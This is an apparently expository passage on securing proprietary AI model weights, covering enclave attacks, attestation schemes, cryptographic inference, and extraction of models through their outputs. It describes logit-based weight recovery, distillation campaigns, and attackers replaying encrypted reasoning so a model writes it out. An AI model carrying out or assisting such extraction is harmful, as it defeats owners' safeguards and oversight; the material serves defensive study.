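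Chuang and colleagues raise a similar objection. They found that many services use enclaves specifically so that customers don't have to trust the operator, even though the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security. KU Leuven adds that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace.

Intel disclosed the limitation four years before the attacks, and a careful buyer could have read about it. But model owners buy this protection because the host may want to copy the model, and when the host also owns the building, the most likely attacker is one with the physical access that Intel excluded. Today's hardware therefore falls short of RAND's requirement that enclaves protect weights against physical attack.

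### Keeping the server in a guarded building

The chips can't stop an interposer, so the obvious response is to keep interposers away from them. According to the forum post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An attacker using TEE.fail there would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a server and retrieve the results, and other people would probably notice.

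A corrupt employee or a secret government order to the provider is still a risk. But this is good protection for most commercial models, and the owner has to do little more than choose a reputable host.

A data centre's physical protection doesn't cover a model on the customer's premises. A sealed appliance is meant to provide some of that protection there. One example is the Gemini machine, whose reseller claims that it shuts down when someone tampers with it. The security of such an appliance depends heavily on how well it detects that someone has reached its memory modules.

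An owner who relies on a data centre's guards also needs to know that the server is in that data centre. An ordinary attestation shows which software is running but not where. According to the forum post, Google's confidential virtual machines didn't attach a Google signature proving their location. Because Google also publishes their firmware, someone could run it on a machine at home and produce an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre. Microsoft's cloud does attach such a signature. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie attestations to its own machines, according to the post.

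### Proof of Cloud

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a server prove its location with two independent signatures. One is the processor's usual attestation. The other comes from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records what the machine loaded as it started, and whose identity the cloud provider certifies. Both contain some of the same start-up measurements, so a verifier can compare them and detect an attempt to combine one machine's attestation with another's location certificate.

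A version of the design has been built on Intel servers in Google's cloud. The design wouldn't work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which doesn't yet record enough about what happens after start-up.

The proposal assumes that the cloud provider is a neutral third party that would lose more from a scandal than it could gain from attacking its own servers. This is plausible when the provider holds a bank's records, but less plausible when it hosts a proprietary model and develops competing models itself, as several large cloud companies do.

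A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a register of processors and their locations so that nobody has to rely on one provider's word. At the first level, members physically confirm that a machine is under a particular provider's control. The alliance also plans a level based on TPMs and another with continuous monitoring, but according to the forum post, only the human inspections are running. Inspecting every processor would be slow for a cloud with many thousands of them, but it might be manageable for a model owner with a few dozen important servers.

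### TEE Anchor

Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in 2026, is simpler. Every processor with one of the main enclave technologies has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation or in the chip maker's certificate. An organisation reads the identifiers of the machines it controls and signs a certificate for each. The broker checks the attestation as before, then checks that the processor's identifier matches a certificate from an organisation the model owner trusts.

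The broker accepts statements only from processors on the organisation's list, which stops an attacker from using a signing key stolen from someone else's server. The chip maker's certificate ties each signing key to the processor it came from, so the attacker can forge everything in the statement except which processor signed it.

The check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, which is negligible for a broker that releases a key only when a server starts. TPMs are much slower, at 300 to 550 milliseconds, and have also had security flaws. An organisation can also cancel a certificate immediately if it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai's company developed TEE Anchor and ran these tests itself, and the tests didn't include an attempt to break the check.

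*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July draft (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), describes Intel's similar scheme for its own processors. AMD lets registered cloud providers use signing keys that identify them, but doesn't appear to offer this to other organisations.

None of these schemes protects a machine from the organisation that vouches for it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own servers. A certificate signed by the hospital proves that the server belongs to the hospital, whose staff are the people the model owner is worried about.

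The model owner could sign the certificate instead, after recording the identifier of the processor it has agreed to support. The broker would then reject the second-hand server in the earlier example, and keys stolen from any other server would be useless against this model. Only someone who could attack the approved server might still copy the model. This is worth doing because it rules out most potential attackers and takes almost no effort, even though the hospital's administrators could still succeed.

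Many blockchain networks made a similar change after the 2025 attacks. According to the forum post, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

### Changing the memory encryption

A permanent solution has to change how the processor encrypts memory. Intel once used a better method in the version of SGX for personal computers, which mixed in a value that changed at every write so that repeated data looked different once encrypted. That version supported at most 512 MB of protected memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB.

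The size matters because the processor has to track those changing values. If each 64-byte block of memory needed an 8-byte counter, the counters for 1 TB would take up about 125 GB. The processor would also have to read and update them constantly and stop an attacker from restoring old ones. Performance was one reason Intel discontinued the version for personal computers.

Some recent Intel processors have an optional mode that detects altered memory. Intel recommends it as a defense against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM, but does not claim that it protects against attacks that only read memory traffic, such as WireTap and TEE.fail.

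Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors. Servers bought now will therefore keep this weakness for as long as they run. The researchers expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix.

The Trustless TEE Initiative is a longer-term project to build openly designed chips that resist physical attack. One part is a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny irregularities in its own silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those irregularities. The forum post describes this part as a four-year programme. It would make attestation keys much harder to steal, but the weights would still have to pass through memory.

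## Computing on hidden weights without trusted hardware

Cryptography can hide numbers from the machine that calculates with them, so the model's owner doesn't have to rely on a chip maker or on guards around a server. One main method, homomorphic encryption, lets a machine compute on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. The other, secure multi-party computation, splits the numbers among several machines so that no single share reveals anything, and the machines compute the result together.

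Researchers have developed both methods mainly to protect users' data. A hospital could use them to query a proprietary model without revealing patient records. But many published systems keep the weights on the owner's server, which doesn't help an owner who wants the model to run at the hospital.

### Homomorphic encryption

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on encrypted text with a system named Themis, described in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. The user turns a prompt into numbers, encrypts them with a key that only the user has, and sends them to the server. The server multiplies the encrypted numbers by the model's weights and returns an encrypted result, which the user decrypts.

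The encryption scheme, CKKS, can only add numbers, multiply them and change their order. It cannot directly calculate an exponential or a square root, so the server approximates them with polynomials over the range of values the model normally produces. Each multiplication also uses up some of the encrypted data's capacity for further calculation. A slow operation called bootstrapping restores that capacity.

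The server holds the weights in readable form, and Fan and colleagues state that they don't protect them. The user also needs part of the model, the table that converts each token into numbers. *Themis* is typical in leaving the weights readable. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (2025), for example, describes an encrypted GPT-2 in which the large feed-forward matrices stay unencrypted. If the hospital ran such a system on its own server, it would have the weights, because the encryption only hides the hospital's records from whoever runs the server.

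The owner could reverse the roles by encrypting the weights and letting the hospital compute on them. The result would be encrypted under the owner's key, so the owner would have to decrypt every answer. A dishonest hospital could send a piece of the encrypted weights in place of an answer, and the owner might decrypt it without noticing. The calculation would also be slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

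### Secret sharing

Multi-party computation usually relies on secret sharing. Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 5, and the input is (2, 4). The dot product is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. To hide the weights, the owner gives server A two random numbers and gives server B the numbers that must be added to them to get 3 and 5. All calculations keep only the last two digits, so 103 counts as 3.

| | First weight | Second weight | Dot product with (2, 4) |
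|---|---|---|---|
| Server A's share | 71 | 18 | 142 + 72 = 214, kept as 14 |
| Server B's share | 32 | 87 | 64 + 348 = 412, kept as 12 |
| Sum of the shares | 3 | 5 | 26 |

Each server's share alone reveals nothing about the weights, because every pair of weights is equally consistent with it. Secure aggregation hides hospitals' training updates in much the same way.

Both servers can see the input in this example. If the owner wants to hide that too, the servers need to multiply one hidden number by another, which they can't do separately. The standard solution is to give them shares of two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and of their product $c$, before the calculation starts. To multiply a weight $w$ by an input $x$, the servers reveal only the differences $d = w - a$ and $e = x - b$, then use

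$$wx = c + db + ea + de$$

For $w = 3$ and $x = 2$, take $a = 41$ and $b = 17$. Modulo 100, $c = ab = 697$ becomes 97, and the differences $w - a$ and $x - b$ are 62 and 85. These differences reveal nothing about $w$ and $x$ because $a$ and $b$ are random. The formula gives 97 + 1,054 + 3,485 + 5,270 = 9,906, which becomes 6. Each server can compute its share of this result from its own shares of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The servers can use each set of random numbers only once.

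A whole matrix multiplication takes a single exchange of messages, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026). The operations between multiplications, such as the softmax in a language model's attention layers, take many exchanges and account for most of the running time.

When the weights themselves are split into shares in this way, neither server has a usable copy of the model. This is closer to what the owner wants, but it protects the weights only if different parties control the servers. If the hospital ran both, it could add the shares together and recover every weight. The owner, or someone it trusts, therefore has to run one of the servers and take part in every answer, so the method can't work on an air-gapped site.

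Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55 also assume that every participant follows the procedure, even if they try to learn from what they see. Only four are designed for participants who cheat, as an administrator who wants to steal a model would have reason to do. Das and colleagues count 49 systems that protect both the user's input and the model, but protecting the model can mean only that it is hidden from the user while it stays with the owner.

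### How slow it still is

The table shows some of the strongest results for language models. The figures for Themis come from Fan and colleagues, and the rest come from the survey. The tests of the two oldest systems are still among the largest and fastest.

| System | Method | Parameters | Time | Data exchanged | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | Secret sharing among three parties | 7 billion | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB per token | 20 Gbps local network |
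| SIGMA (2024) | Two parties, plus a dealer that prepares keys | 7–13 billion | 23–38 s per token | 12–19 GB per token, plus 255–419 GB of keys | GPUs; time excludes preparation |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Both methods combined, two parties | 7–8 billion | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token | Ordinary processors |
| NEXUS (2025) | Homomorphic encryption | 7–8 billion | 52 s per token, averaged over 32 requests | Only encrypted inputs and results | Four A100 GPUs |
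| Themis (2026) | Homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | 366 s per 128-token input | Only encrypted inputs and results | One H100 GPU |

Themis processes about 0.35 input tokens per second, not counting the user's preparation and encryption. It is 4.5 times faster than an older method that Fan and colleagues adapted to the same model, mainly because it converts the weights less often into the form the encryption needs. In the older method, that conversion took 64% of the time spent on matrix calculations.

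Several other figures make these systems look faster than they would be in use. NEXUS averages 52 seconds per request only when it processes 32 requests together, and a single request would take about 28 minutes. SIGMA's 38 seconds for the largest model excludes the delivery of 419 GB of keys, which would take about six minutes at 9.4 gigabits per second. *FuseFSS* (2026), which builds on SIGMA, also reports the key overhead for each inference separately. Its delay estimates for a long-distance network assume 400 MB per second, which is probably much faster than the connection between a hospital and a model's owner.

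Das and colleagues projected these figures to a model with 70 billion parameters, the same size as the 140 GB model in the hospital example. Ordinary hardware produces each token in tens of milliseconds, while PUMA would need about 27 minutes, BumbleBee about 2.3 hours, and SIGMA about two minutes, plus 1.4 TB of keys. At PUMA's rate, a 200-token answer would take almost four days. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, exchanging the data for each token would take 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the computers were.

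These projections extend far beyond the models anyone tested, and the systems' results are hard to rank. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable. *Cachemir* (2026), for instance, calculated its competitors' running times from the number of operations instead of measuring them. But the survey puts the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times, which is too large for differences between the systems to matter much to a model's owner.

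Progress on model size has also stalled. The largest model under conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 and 13 billion in 2024, and no larger one had appeared by mid-2026. Demonstrations with larger models relied on compromises. CryptoMoE ran a 16.4-billion-parameter model but used only about 2.8 billion of its parameters for each token, and FLUTE encrypted only part of a 70-billion-parameter model.

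In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that homomorphic encryption wasn't mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. That still holds for large models that have to answer promptly. It is less true of small jobs that can wait, since one GPU running Themis could process about 236 short texts a day. Even then, the owner would have to keep the readable weights on its own server.

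### SLIP

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this overhead by hiding only part of the model. Singular value decomposition splits any weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. The owner keeps the few strongest patterns of selected layers on a trusted server and sends everything else to the partner's device. The device does most of the arithmetic, using weights that are meant to be useless on their own.

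In LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small, removing fewer than 10 of the strongest patterns from some types of layer in a single block raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from about 10 to thousands.

As with an untrusted accelerator, a split layer's true inputs and outputs must stay hidden from the device, so the owner masks them. The owner's part of the matrix is $W_C$, the device's part is $W_D$ and the layer's input is $a$. Before the model runs, the owner picks random numbers $r$ and computes $W_D r$. During the run, the owner sends $a + r$ to the device, which returns $W_D(a + r)$. The owner then subtracts $W_D r$ and adds $W_C a$ to get the correct result. Because the arithmetic wraps around as in the secret-sharing example, the masked input looks completely random to the device.

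The masking is sound, but the proof that SLIP protects the model also assumes a "safe" split, meaning that the device's part gives an attacker essentially no advantage over someone who can only ask the model questions. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument more formal and adds checks that catch a device returning false results. It still assumes a safe split, and describes the choice of the strongest patterns as a heuristic.

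The evidence for safety is thin. Refael and colleagues tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2 by fine-tuning it on a public dataset. They failed when the device held 92% to 97.5% of the model, but found that repair became easier when more of the model was exposed. These tests don't rule out a better attack. An attacker might train on the protected model's answers, or copy the missing patterns from a public model that the owner had fine-tuned.

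Refael and colleagues show that hiding one pattern is not enough, because the patterns are at right angles to one another and the visible ones reveal the direction of the missing one. They suggest hiding about 50, but the visible patterns still narrow the attacker's search. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the visible part shows which 50 directions are missing on each side. The attacker then needs only the 2,500 numbers that determine how to combine them, compared with 16.8 million in the whole matrix. Rounding the exposed weights would blur the directions somewhat. The fine-tuning tests used ordinary low-rank adapters, which don't exploit this shortcut.

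The 2024 procedure has another weakness where split and unsplit layers meet. The device runs the unsplit layers alone, so it has the input to the first split layer. The owner then sends it the unmasked output of the last split layer so that it can continue. If only one layer lies between those points, the device may obtain the inputs and outputs that the mask was supposed to hide. Splitting every layer in a block, as Refael and colleagues propose, makes this much harder to exploit. Jain and colleagues' protocol masks every layer but requires more exchanges.

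Computing $W_D r$ takes as much work as the multiplication itself, as with a fully random mask in an enclave. The proof requires a new $r$ each time, so the owner can do this work in advance but can't avoid it. Refael and colleagues' speed estimate, however, appears to assume that the owner mixes 50 stored masks. A shortcut much like this one let attackers recover TransLinkGuard's secret order.

The reported delay of 222 milliseconds, for a simplified version of Llama 2 with a 32-token input, was calculated, not measured. It includes the network's 35-millisecond delay only once, although the two machines must exchange data for each of 70 split layers. Counting it for every layer gives 2.45 seconds. The listed layer sizes also imply about 74 MB of traffic, which would take about 3 seconds at the assumed speed of 25 MB per second, so a realistic total is more than 5 seconds. Putting the trusted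 part in an enclave beside the device would remove most of the delay, but the owner would then depend on trusted hardware again.

SLIP would suit the hospital poorly. The owner's server receives the input, so patient records would leave the building, and the hospital would need a connection for every answer.

### Program obfuscation

Ideally, the owner could turn the model into a program that anyone can run but nobody can recover its weights from. The program would run on an air-gapped server without an enclave or the owner's help. Cryptographers call this program obfuscation, and they have designed versions with mathematical security arguments, unlike the low-overhead algebraic disguises that attackers have broken.

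These versions are far too slow. Refael and colleagues cite an estimate for a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1. Obfuscating it would take 23.5 minutes, the obfuscated program would take up 11.6 GB, and each run would take 77 seconds. An ordinary processor can make the same check almost instantly, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token. Jain and colleagues repeated the estimate in October 2025 and still considered the method extremely impractical.

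## Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect program obfuscation or a flawless enclave wouldn't stop someone from imitating a model through its answers. The hospital's doctors have to read the answers to use the model, and anyone who can read them can save them and train another model on them. To limit imitation, the owner has to control what the answers contain, how many there are and who gets them.

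With nothing but answers, an attacker can either calculate some of the model's weights exactly or train a surrogate.

### Measuring a copy

Two common measures of a surrogate's quality are task accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, and agreement, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong.

Suppose the chest-scan model and a surrogate are each right about 900 of 1,000 scans. They agree on all 1,000 if they make the same 100 mistakes, but on only 800 if they are wrong about different scans. A competitor who wants to sell diagnoses needs the surrogate to be accurate, while someone who tests scans on it to find one that fools the original needs it to agree with the original.

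Researchers don't report these measures consistently. Of the attacks on disguised weights described earlier, Collapse was judged by accuracy and ArrowRevelio mainly by agreement, so their results aren't directly comparable. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks that train surrogates of image classifiers, finds no well-established practice for evaluating them. It proposes comparing attacks by their threat models. This makes sense because an attacker who starts with some of the original training pictures has a much easier job than one who starts with none. A fair test also needs a baseline showing how well the attacker could have done without the original's answers.

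### What output scores reveal

A language model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In the last step, it multiplies a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h$, by a matrix of weights, $W$:

$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, and this gives the attacker an opening. Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers:

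$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 2) produce the scores (3, 1, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 3, 0). A third hidden state, (2, −1), produces (2, −1, 1, 5), which is the first list of scores minus the second. Every later list is also a combination of the first two, so an attacker who sees only the scores can tell that the hidden state has two numbers.

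The same thing happens with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. The attacker asks varied questions and collects the lists of scores. Only the first 2,048 lists add something new. Rounding introduces small errors, so in practice the attacker uses singular value decomposition and looks for where the strength of the patterns suddenly drops.

The attacker can also learn most of $W$ from the lists. In the toy example, the first two lists, written side by side as columns, equal $W$ multiplied by a matrix of the two hidden states. The attacker doesn't know the hidden states, so they have $W$ only up to an unknown mixing of its columns. They can't identify the mixing by asking more questions, because a model that used the mixed matrix and undid the mixing one step earlier would give exactly the same answers.

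Few providers return every score. Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), call an interface that does so a "strawman" and use it only as a first step. They then show how to rebuild the full list from an interface that returns only the top few scores. Some interfaces let users raise the scores of chosen tokens to encourage particular words. An attacker can use this to push any token into the top few, read its score and subtract the amount they added. If the interface returns five scores and one of them serves as a fixed reference, each request reveals four new ones. A full list then takes 12,500 requests, and 2,048 lists take about 26 million, though each request can be only a few tokens long.

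With this method, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found that the models' hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They also found the hidden-state size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main products, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One effective change is to stop users from adjusting scores and reading them in the same request.

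The result was important because it showed that a commercial interface could leak exact weights, but it was far from a usable copy. Llama-3-8B, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so its final layer has about 525 million of the model's 8 billion weights. An attacker with only that layer would lack the other 93% and couldn't run the model.

### Training on answers

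Imitation is less exact and much more useful. Training makes the surrogate more likely to give the answers that the attacker has saved. For a question $x$ and an answer with the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the probability the surrogate gives to the token that the original actually used. If that probability is 0.1, the token adds 2.3 to the total. If it is 0.9, the token adds only 0.1.

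This is usually called distillation. It is a normal way for a company to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model, but using it on someone else's model is disputed.

A surrogate learns more from each answer if the answer includes scores. If the chest-scan model returns only "pneumonia", the surrogate learns only the top diagnosis. If it returns 70% pneumonia, 25% tuberculosis and 5% healthy, the surrogate also learns how likely the alternatives were. Withholding the scores is therefore worth doing, though it inconveniences honest developers who use them to decide when to refer a case to a person. An attacker can still recover some of this information if the model picks its answers at random according to its scores. Asking the same question 1,000 times will usually reveal a 70% score to within three percentage points. This is slow, and it doesn't work on a model that always gives its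 top answer.

An attacker can also use the original model to grade answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could guide the training of DeepSeek's own model. A surrogate trained this way writes its own answers but copies the original's judgement of what a good answer is.

### Hidden reasoning

Recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers usually hide this reasoning. For a hard mathematics problem, the answer may be a single number, while the reasoning shows how to break the problem down and where the model corrected itself. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes a statement in which Anthropic calls transcripts of this reasoning the most valuable data for distillation.

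OpenAI hides the model's reasoning with encryption. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the user's computer receives the reasoning as an encrypted block and sends it back with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The model can then continue from its earlier reasoning, so something on OpenAI's side must decrypt the block.

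In July 2026, attackers took advantage of this by copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asking the model there to write it out in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* correctly stresses that nobody broke the encryption or got into a database, but the attackers didn't need to do either. A loader that leaks weights from inside a sound enclave fails in much the same way, because an authorised program reads the secret and passes it on.

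Independent researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August 2026, describes how they gave encrypted reasoning from each company's strongest models to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out. Tom's Hardware reports that the attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the findings.

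An attacker can sometimes copy a model without seeing its hidden reasoning. Anthropic describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. This reasoning may not match what Claude originally did, but it can still be good training material.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

Complaints about large-scale distillation began with DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. OpenAI complained privately soon afterwards, and on 12 February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood treats R1 as the product of a distillation attack. He points out that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data, but this is weak evidence because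 such data can come from many places.

Google Cloud reported a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning in the user's language. Google took the range of questions as a sign that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google claims it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

Anthropic made the largest accusations in February 2026, when it reported 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

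The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much higher. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek, and 3.4 million in June and July to Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. Anthropic also names Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

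Some of this traffic came from real customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests meant for its own Kimi models to Claude and showed its users Claude's answers. Such requests are hard to tell from ordinary use because real users wrote them for their own purposes. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, similarly considers buying other people's conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

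All these figures are the companies' own. Anthropic bases its February attributions on internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is the right kind of evidence, but the post doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check it. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July attack, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company gave no technical evidence and declined to share more "for security reasons".

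On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from American models. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

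The accused companies have said little. Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported on the accusation against it (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng as calling the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too.

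The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts. The weakness of the American figures is that they measure how many questions were asked, not the results. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that they don't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. Nobody has published a comparison of a Chinese model's accuracy when trained with and without Claude's answers, which would settle how well the copying works.

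### Why limits on each account fail

The simplest defence is to cap the number of questions each account can ask. The table uses counts from Anthropic's September report and from OpenAI to work out how heavily the accounts were used.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and Claude, busiest day | Almost 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
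| Zhipu and Claude, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Moonshot and Claude, forwarded requests, 10 days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| July attack on OpenAI, 2 days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 2 |

A cap of 500 questions a day would have slowed Alibaba's accounts but not those of the other three groups. A cap low enough to affect the last two would make the product useless to paying customers. Attackers can also respond to any cap by opening more accounts.

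The owner can make accounts harder to open. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which attackers had exploited most. But the laboratories buy access from resellers, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Anthropic now says the networks control hundreds of thousands of accounts, using false identities and stolen payment details, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

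Providers can detect copying more reliably by looking at many accounts together. A single request for an expert data analysis is harmless, but when tens of thousands of versions of it arrive from hundreds of accounts, at coordinated times and with shared payment methods, a provider can be fairly sure that one organisation is behind them. The attacker can vary the wording and timing, but this takes effort and slows the collection of answers.

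### Blocking the extraction of reasoning

Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%.

Some of the methods restrict where hidden reasoning can be used. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that API accounts opened since 31 August can't edit some earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read reasoning from newer ones. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning. These rules address the kind of replay the August researchers used.

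Anthropic also added a two-stage classifier that looks for and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Some people ask Claude to repeat its reasoning character by character. In one test, a laboratory sent 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. People who keep trying face lower usage limits and bans, sometimes within two hours.

The headline figure covers only reasoning tokens extracted on Anthropic's own platform, by Anthropic's own measurement, and no outsider has audited it. It presumably leaves out extraction that Anthropic fails to recognise. It also leaves out ordinary answers, which an attacker can still train on. Anthropic says it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

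IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that the two companies turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls. No public evidence supports the report so far, but it is plausible. A laboratory that wants training data has several strong models to choose from, and one company's defences don't protect another company's models.

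The safeguards also cause problems for honest users. Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate at less than 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At that rate, Claude would wrongly refuse fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, so a customer might have to pay for a mistaken refusal. Some developers had to update their software. Anthropic also reports turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, and a smaller company might find that lost revenue hard to accept.

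### Changing the answers

An owner who suspects an account of copying its model can leave the account open and give it worse answers. The three US agencies recommend targeted changes to the responses such accounts receive, and Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's output less useful for training without making it worse for customers. There is some evidence that this can deter attackers. Anthropic claims that Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards degraded the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model.

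Deliberately weakening answers to suspected distillers could be dangerous if someone mistakes a hospital for one. A doctor would know to look elsewhere if Claude refused a request, but not if it gave a weakened answer. Altered answers seem acceptable only where a mistake would do little harm, or where the change removes detail without making anything false. A determined attacker can also ask the same question from a second account and compare the answers.

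### Proving that someone copied

If prevention fails, a watermark in the model's answers can give the owner some evidence of copying. For example, the owner can divide the vocabulary into two halves according to a secret rule and make the model slightly more likely to use words from the first half. Readers won't notice, but a surrogate trained on enough of these answers may pick up the same bias.

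The owner can test a suspect model by counting how often it picks words from the first half. In 1,000 word choices, an unrelated model should do so about 500 times, give or take 16. If the suspect model does so 560 times, the excess of 60 is almost four times the usual variation, and an unrelated model would get that far by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The calculation assumes that the choices are independent and that the secret rule has nothing to do with normal English, so a careful owner would run the same test on models known not to be copies.

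A distiller can weaken the watermark by having another model reword the answers before training on them, or by mixing them with other text. The watermark also has to be in place before the copying starts, and it slightly affects every customer's answers.

Fingerprints are better evidence of weight theft than of imitation. To make one, the owner trains the model to give a strange answer to a few secret questions, for example a particular rare diagnosis for 20 specially made scans. Stolen weights carry these answers with them, but an imitation probably won't give them, because the imitator is unlikely to have asked those questions. The final layer can also serve as a natural fingerprint. If a suspect model's interface reveals enough scores, the owner can check them for the original's pattern, which a stolen copy would share and an imitation generally wouldn't.

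Similar answers alone prove very little, as IBTimes UK points out. Two models can resemble each other because they learned from the same public text, which now includes a lot of text written by other models. Even good proof of copying may only show a breach of contract. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models, but they are hard to enforce against a company in another country.

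### Imitation on the customer's premises

Most of these defences depend on the provider seeing the questions. When the model runs on the hospital's air-gapped server, its owner can't notice a suspicious pattern or ban an account. The clinics with X-ray machines can also feed scans to the model day and night without the owner seeing them.

The software inside the enclave could enforce a cap of its own. RAND's suggested cap on outgoing data, about 55 tokens per second for the 140 GB model, allows about 1.7 billion tokens a year. At 500 tokens per answer, this is nearly 3.5 million answers, close to Anthropic's February figure for Moonshot. A cap that would make smuggling out the weights very slow would therefore still allow a distillation campaign.

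## What partners may see: telemetry and evaluation harnesses

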